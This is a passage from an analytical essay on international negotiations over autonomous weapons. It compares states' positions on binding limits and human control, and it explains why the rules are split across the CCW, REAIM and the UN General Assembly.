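China spoke in favor of new rules at the preparatory meeting but abstained in October on the call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China would probably have voted yes if it had been eager for a protocol.

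The table compares ten governments' answers on limits and on human control.

| State | New binding limits on autonomous weapons | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes them; proposed five years of work on a non-binding text | Requires "appropriate" human judgment in its own policy but rejects control as a legal standard |
| Russia | Opposes any new restriction | Accepts human control if each state chooses its form |
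| Israel | Opposes them | Regards a person's choice of target as the critical judgment |
| China | Supports new rules in general but abstained on negotiations | Wants a narrow definition, which would leave many weapons outside the rules |
| India | Wants more deliberation first | Accepts the GGE's wording but treats its measures as examples |
| Turkey | Opposes a binding instrument based on the GGE's text | Accepts control as policy, not law, and wants weapons to keep working when jammed |
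| South Korea | Considers them premature | Accepts the GGE's wording but treats its measures as examples |
| France | Open to negotiating a mix of binding and non-binding rules | Derives control from commanders' existing duties |
| Brazil | Wants a binding protocol soon | Wants people to determine the time and circumstances of an attack as well as its target |
| Austria | Wants a binding protocol soon | Rejects a single authorisation before launch |

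Brazil and Austria are strict on both questions, and Israel is permissive on both. Several other states do not fit on a single scale. Russia is the firmest opponent of limits, yet it accepts the phrase "human control" more readily than the United States, whose directive is far more detailed than anything Russia has agreed to. China is more open to new rules than either, but its definition would exempt many weapons from them. France believes that existing law already requires control. Russia and Turkey use that argument against writing a treaty, but France is still prepared to negotiate one.

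These mismatches help explain what happened in 2026. In September the GGE could agree on several paragraphs about control because nobody had to decide whether they would become law. In November the parties had to discuss that question, and the agreement on control helped little.

### Why the rules are in several places

The consensus rule is the most common explanation for why the rules are split across forums. It explains much of the outcome in the CCW, where a majority of parties wanted negotiations but did not get them, and it gave treaty supporters a reason to go to the General Assembly.

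But the consensus rule cannot be the whole cause. REAIM has no veto, since a state that dislikes a document can decline to endorse it, yet endorsements fell from about 60 in 2024 to 45 in 2026, and both the United States and China stayed out. The General Assembly has no veto either, and Russia, Israel and the United States vote against its resolutions. Yet all three accepted a text in the GGE, where any party can object. Agreement was possible there because the text's legal nature remained open. A consensus forum also produced the binding protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions.

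Majority voting in the CCW would have changed the treaty's content more than its membership. If the CCW had decided by majority vote in November, the seven states might have won their one-year mandate, but Russia, Israel and the United States could still have stayed out of the resulting protocol.

Rivalry explains that reluctance better. A state that fears an opponent's drones has reason to avoid any promise the opponent might not keep, whatever the forum. If rivalry were the main cause, though, each state should behave the same way in every forum. Russia nearly does, and Israel comes close, although it joined the US-led declaration. The United States does not. After its change of government, it turned against both REAIM and the military AI resolution, which it voted for in 2024 and against in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet in September 2026 the same government accepted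 the GGE's text. Fear of rivals can explain why great powers avoid binding limits, but it doesn't explain which non-binding documents they sign.

The rules are split partly because the forums cover different subjects. The CCW deals with weapons, so logistics, training and software like Maven are outside the GGE's mandate. Even governments that agreed about everything would need another forum to discuss them. This explains the separate talks on military AI, but not the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, which cover the same subject as the CCW.

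Those resolutions look more like forum-shopping, in which a state prefers the body whose rules favour the result it wants. Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, calls it "the best possible platform" and discussion elsewhere "counterproductive". Supporters of a treaty turned to the Assembly, where they have a majority. The United States wrote its own declaration and invited other states to join. Yet Brazil and South Africa also want to negotiate in the CCW, although a majority vote would suit them better, because they want the major military powers to be part of the result.

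Forum-shopping also needs a cause, since a state has little reason to look for friendlier rules unless it expects to lose under the present ones. The most convincing account combines the explanations. Governments disagree about binding limits, largely because of their rivals. The consensus rule turns that disagreement into a stalemate, and the side that is losing patience opens a second forum. Differences of subject would have produced some division anyway, and it grew worse when a new US government withdrew from voluntary arrangements the country had helped to build.

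### Fragmentation as an argument

Diplomats also use the word "fragmentation" to support different proposals. India told the September meeting that the talks should not lead to "fragmentation of the normative sphere" and that states must avoid parallel mandates and rules. South Korea warned that fragmented efforts would undermine the coherence of the work. Both want the subject to stay in the CCW, and their argument protects that forum, which cannot adopt anything they oppose. Neither asked for negotiations to begin.

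South Korea objects to a second set of rules on autonomous weapons, but it helped to found REAIM and leads the UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands. These positions are largely consistent, because the newer forums mostly deal with other uses of AI.

South Africa shares India's fear of parallel forums but, unlike India, wants the CCW to start negotiating. Its reasoning implies that the CCW has to produce results if it is the right forum.

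Austria is more concerned that each state will interpret the law in its own way than that states will meet in too many forums. One army might treat an order to attack "enemy trucks" as choosing a specific group of targets, while its ally treats the same order as launching an autonomous weapon. Keeping every delegation in a single forum for another decade would not solve that problem, but a treaty outside the CCW might, at least among the states that join it.

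Opponents of parallel forums have a stronger case when the existing forum is making progress. In September they could point to an agreed text. If the GGE has no instrument by 2028, calling for unity will amount to asking others to keep waiting.

### What several forums cost and offer

Attending all these meetings takes people and money. In 2026 the GGE met for ten days, the preparatory committee for three and the Review Conference for five, with three days planned for the UN talks on military AI and two for the REAIM summit. That makes 23 days, not counting the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which sits for weeks. The United States can send specialists to each meeting, but a small country may have one diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament questions. This is one reason Panama wanted fewer days if the GGE was only going to hold discussions.

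The division also leaves gaps. Suppose a program recommends that a commander attack an artillery unit, and the commander sends a drone to find and destroy the unit's vehicles. The GGE's text covers the drone. REAIM's principle that software should support human judgment covers the program, if the state endorsed that principle. Neither deals properly with the two together, even though a mistaken recommendation determines where the drone will search. The division also lets a government cite whichever standard is most convenient.

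Splitting the rules across forums also has benefits. More than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW, including some where autonomous weapons might one day appear. The 2024 resolution allowed all states to join talks in New York for the first time. REAIM can work on operator training and audit trails without waiting for a definition of autonomous weapons. When Russia stops a meeting in Geneva, discussions elsewhere can continue.

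A second forum may also put pressure on the first. The General Assembly's committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in early November 2023, and about two weeks later the CCW parties gave the GGE the mandate that led to the agreed text. This timing fits the campaigners' suspicion about the mandate's purpose but is only suggestive, since the parties were due to decide on a mandate that month anyway. Still, the possibility that others might leave the CCW gives states that value it a reason to make concessions there, though not states that would be content with no rules at all.

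### Ways around the consensus rule

Supporters who run out of patience could use Article 8 of the convention to call a negotiating conference. They would need a majority of 65 of the 128 parties, and Human Rights Watch counts 70 that support negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) suggested in August that states consider a procedural route if they could not agree on a mandate by consensus, and Panama mentioned Article 8 in September.

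The majority would be lost if six of the 70 states hesitated, and some might, since signing a statement in favour of negotiations is easier than forcing a conference on Russia and the United States. Under the article, such a conference also adopts protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention in 1980, which was without a vote, and opponents would argue that this gives each state a veto again.

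The General Assembly could instead convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt that treaty, but it has only 75 parties. The 163 votes of October 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how many states would join a treaty on autonomous weapons. Willing governments could also negotiate one on their own, as they did with cluster munitions.

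Either route would let supporters write the rules they want, including the ban on targeting people that the GGE left out, but would not bring in the leading producers. Leaving the GGE early could also weaken it, since states with their own treaty would have less reason to spend time on a text for everyone.

States could delay that choice, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. They negotiated it under a consensus rule until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft. Its supporters took the same draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined seven years later. Russia and India have stayed out, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

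Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if one or two governments block a finished instrument. They therefore have reason to stay in the GGE and make the draft as strong as they can, even if they expect a veto. Opponents also have reason to weaken the draft early, because a text with little substance would not be worth taking to New York.
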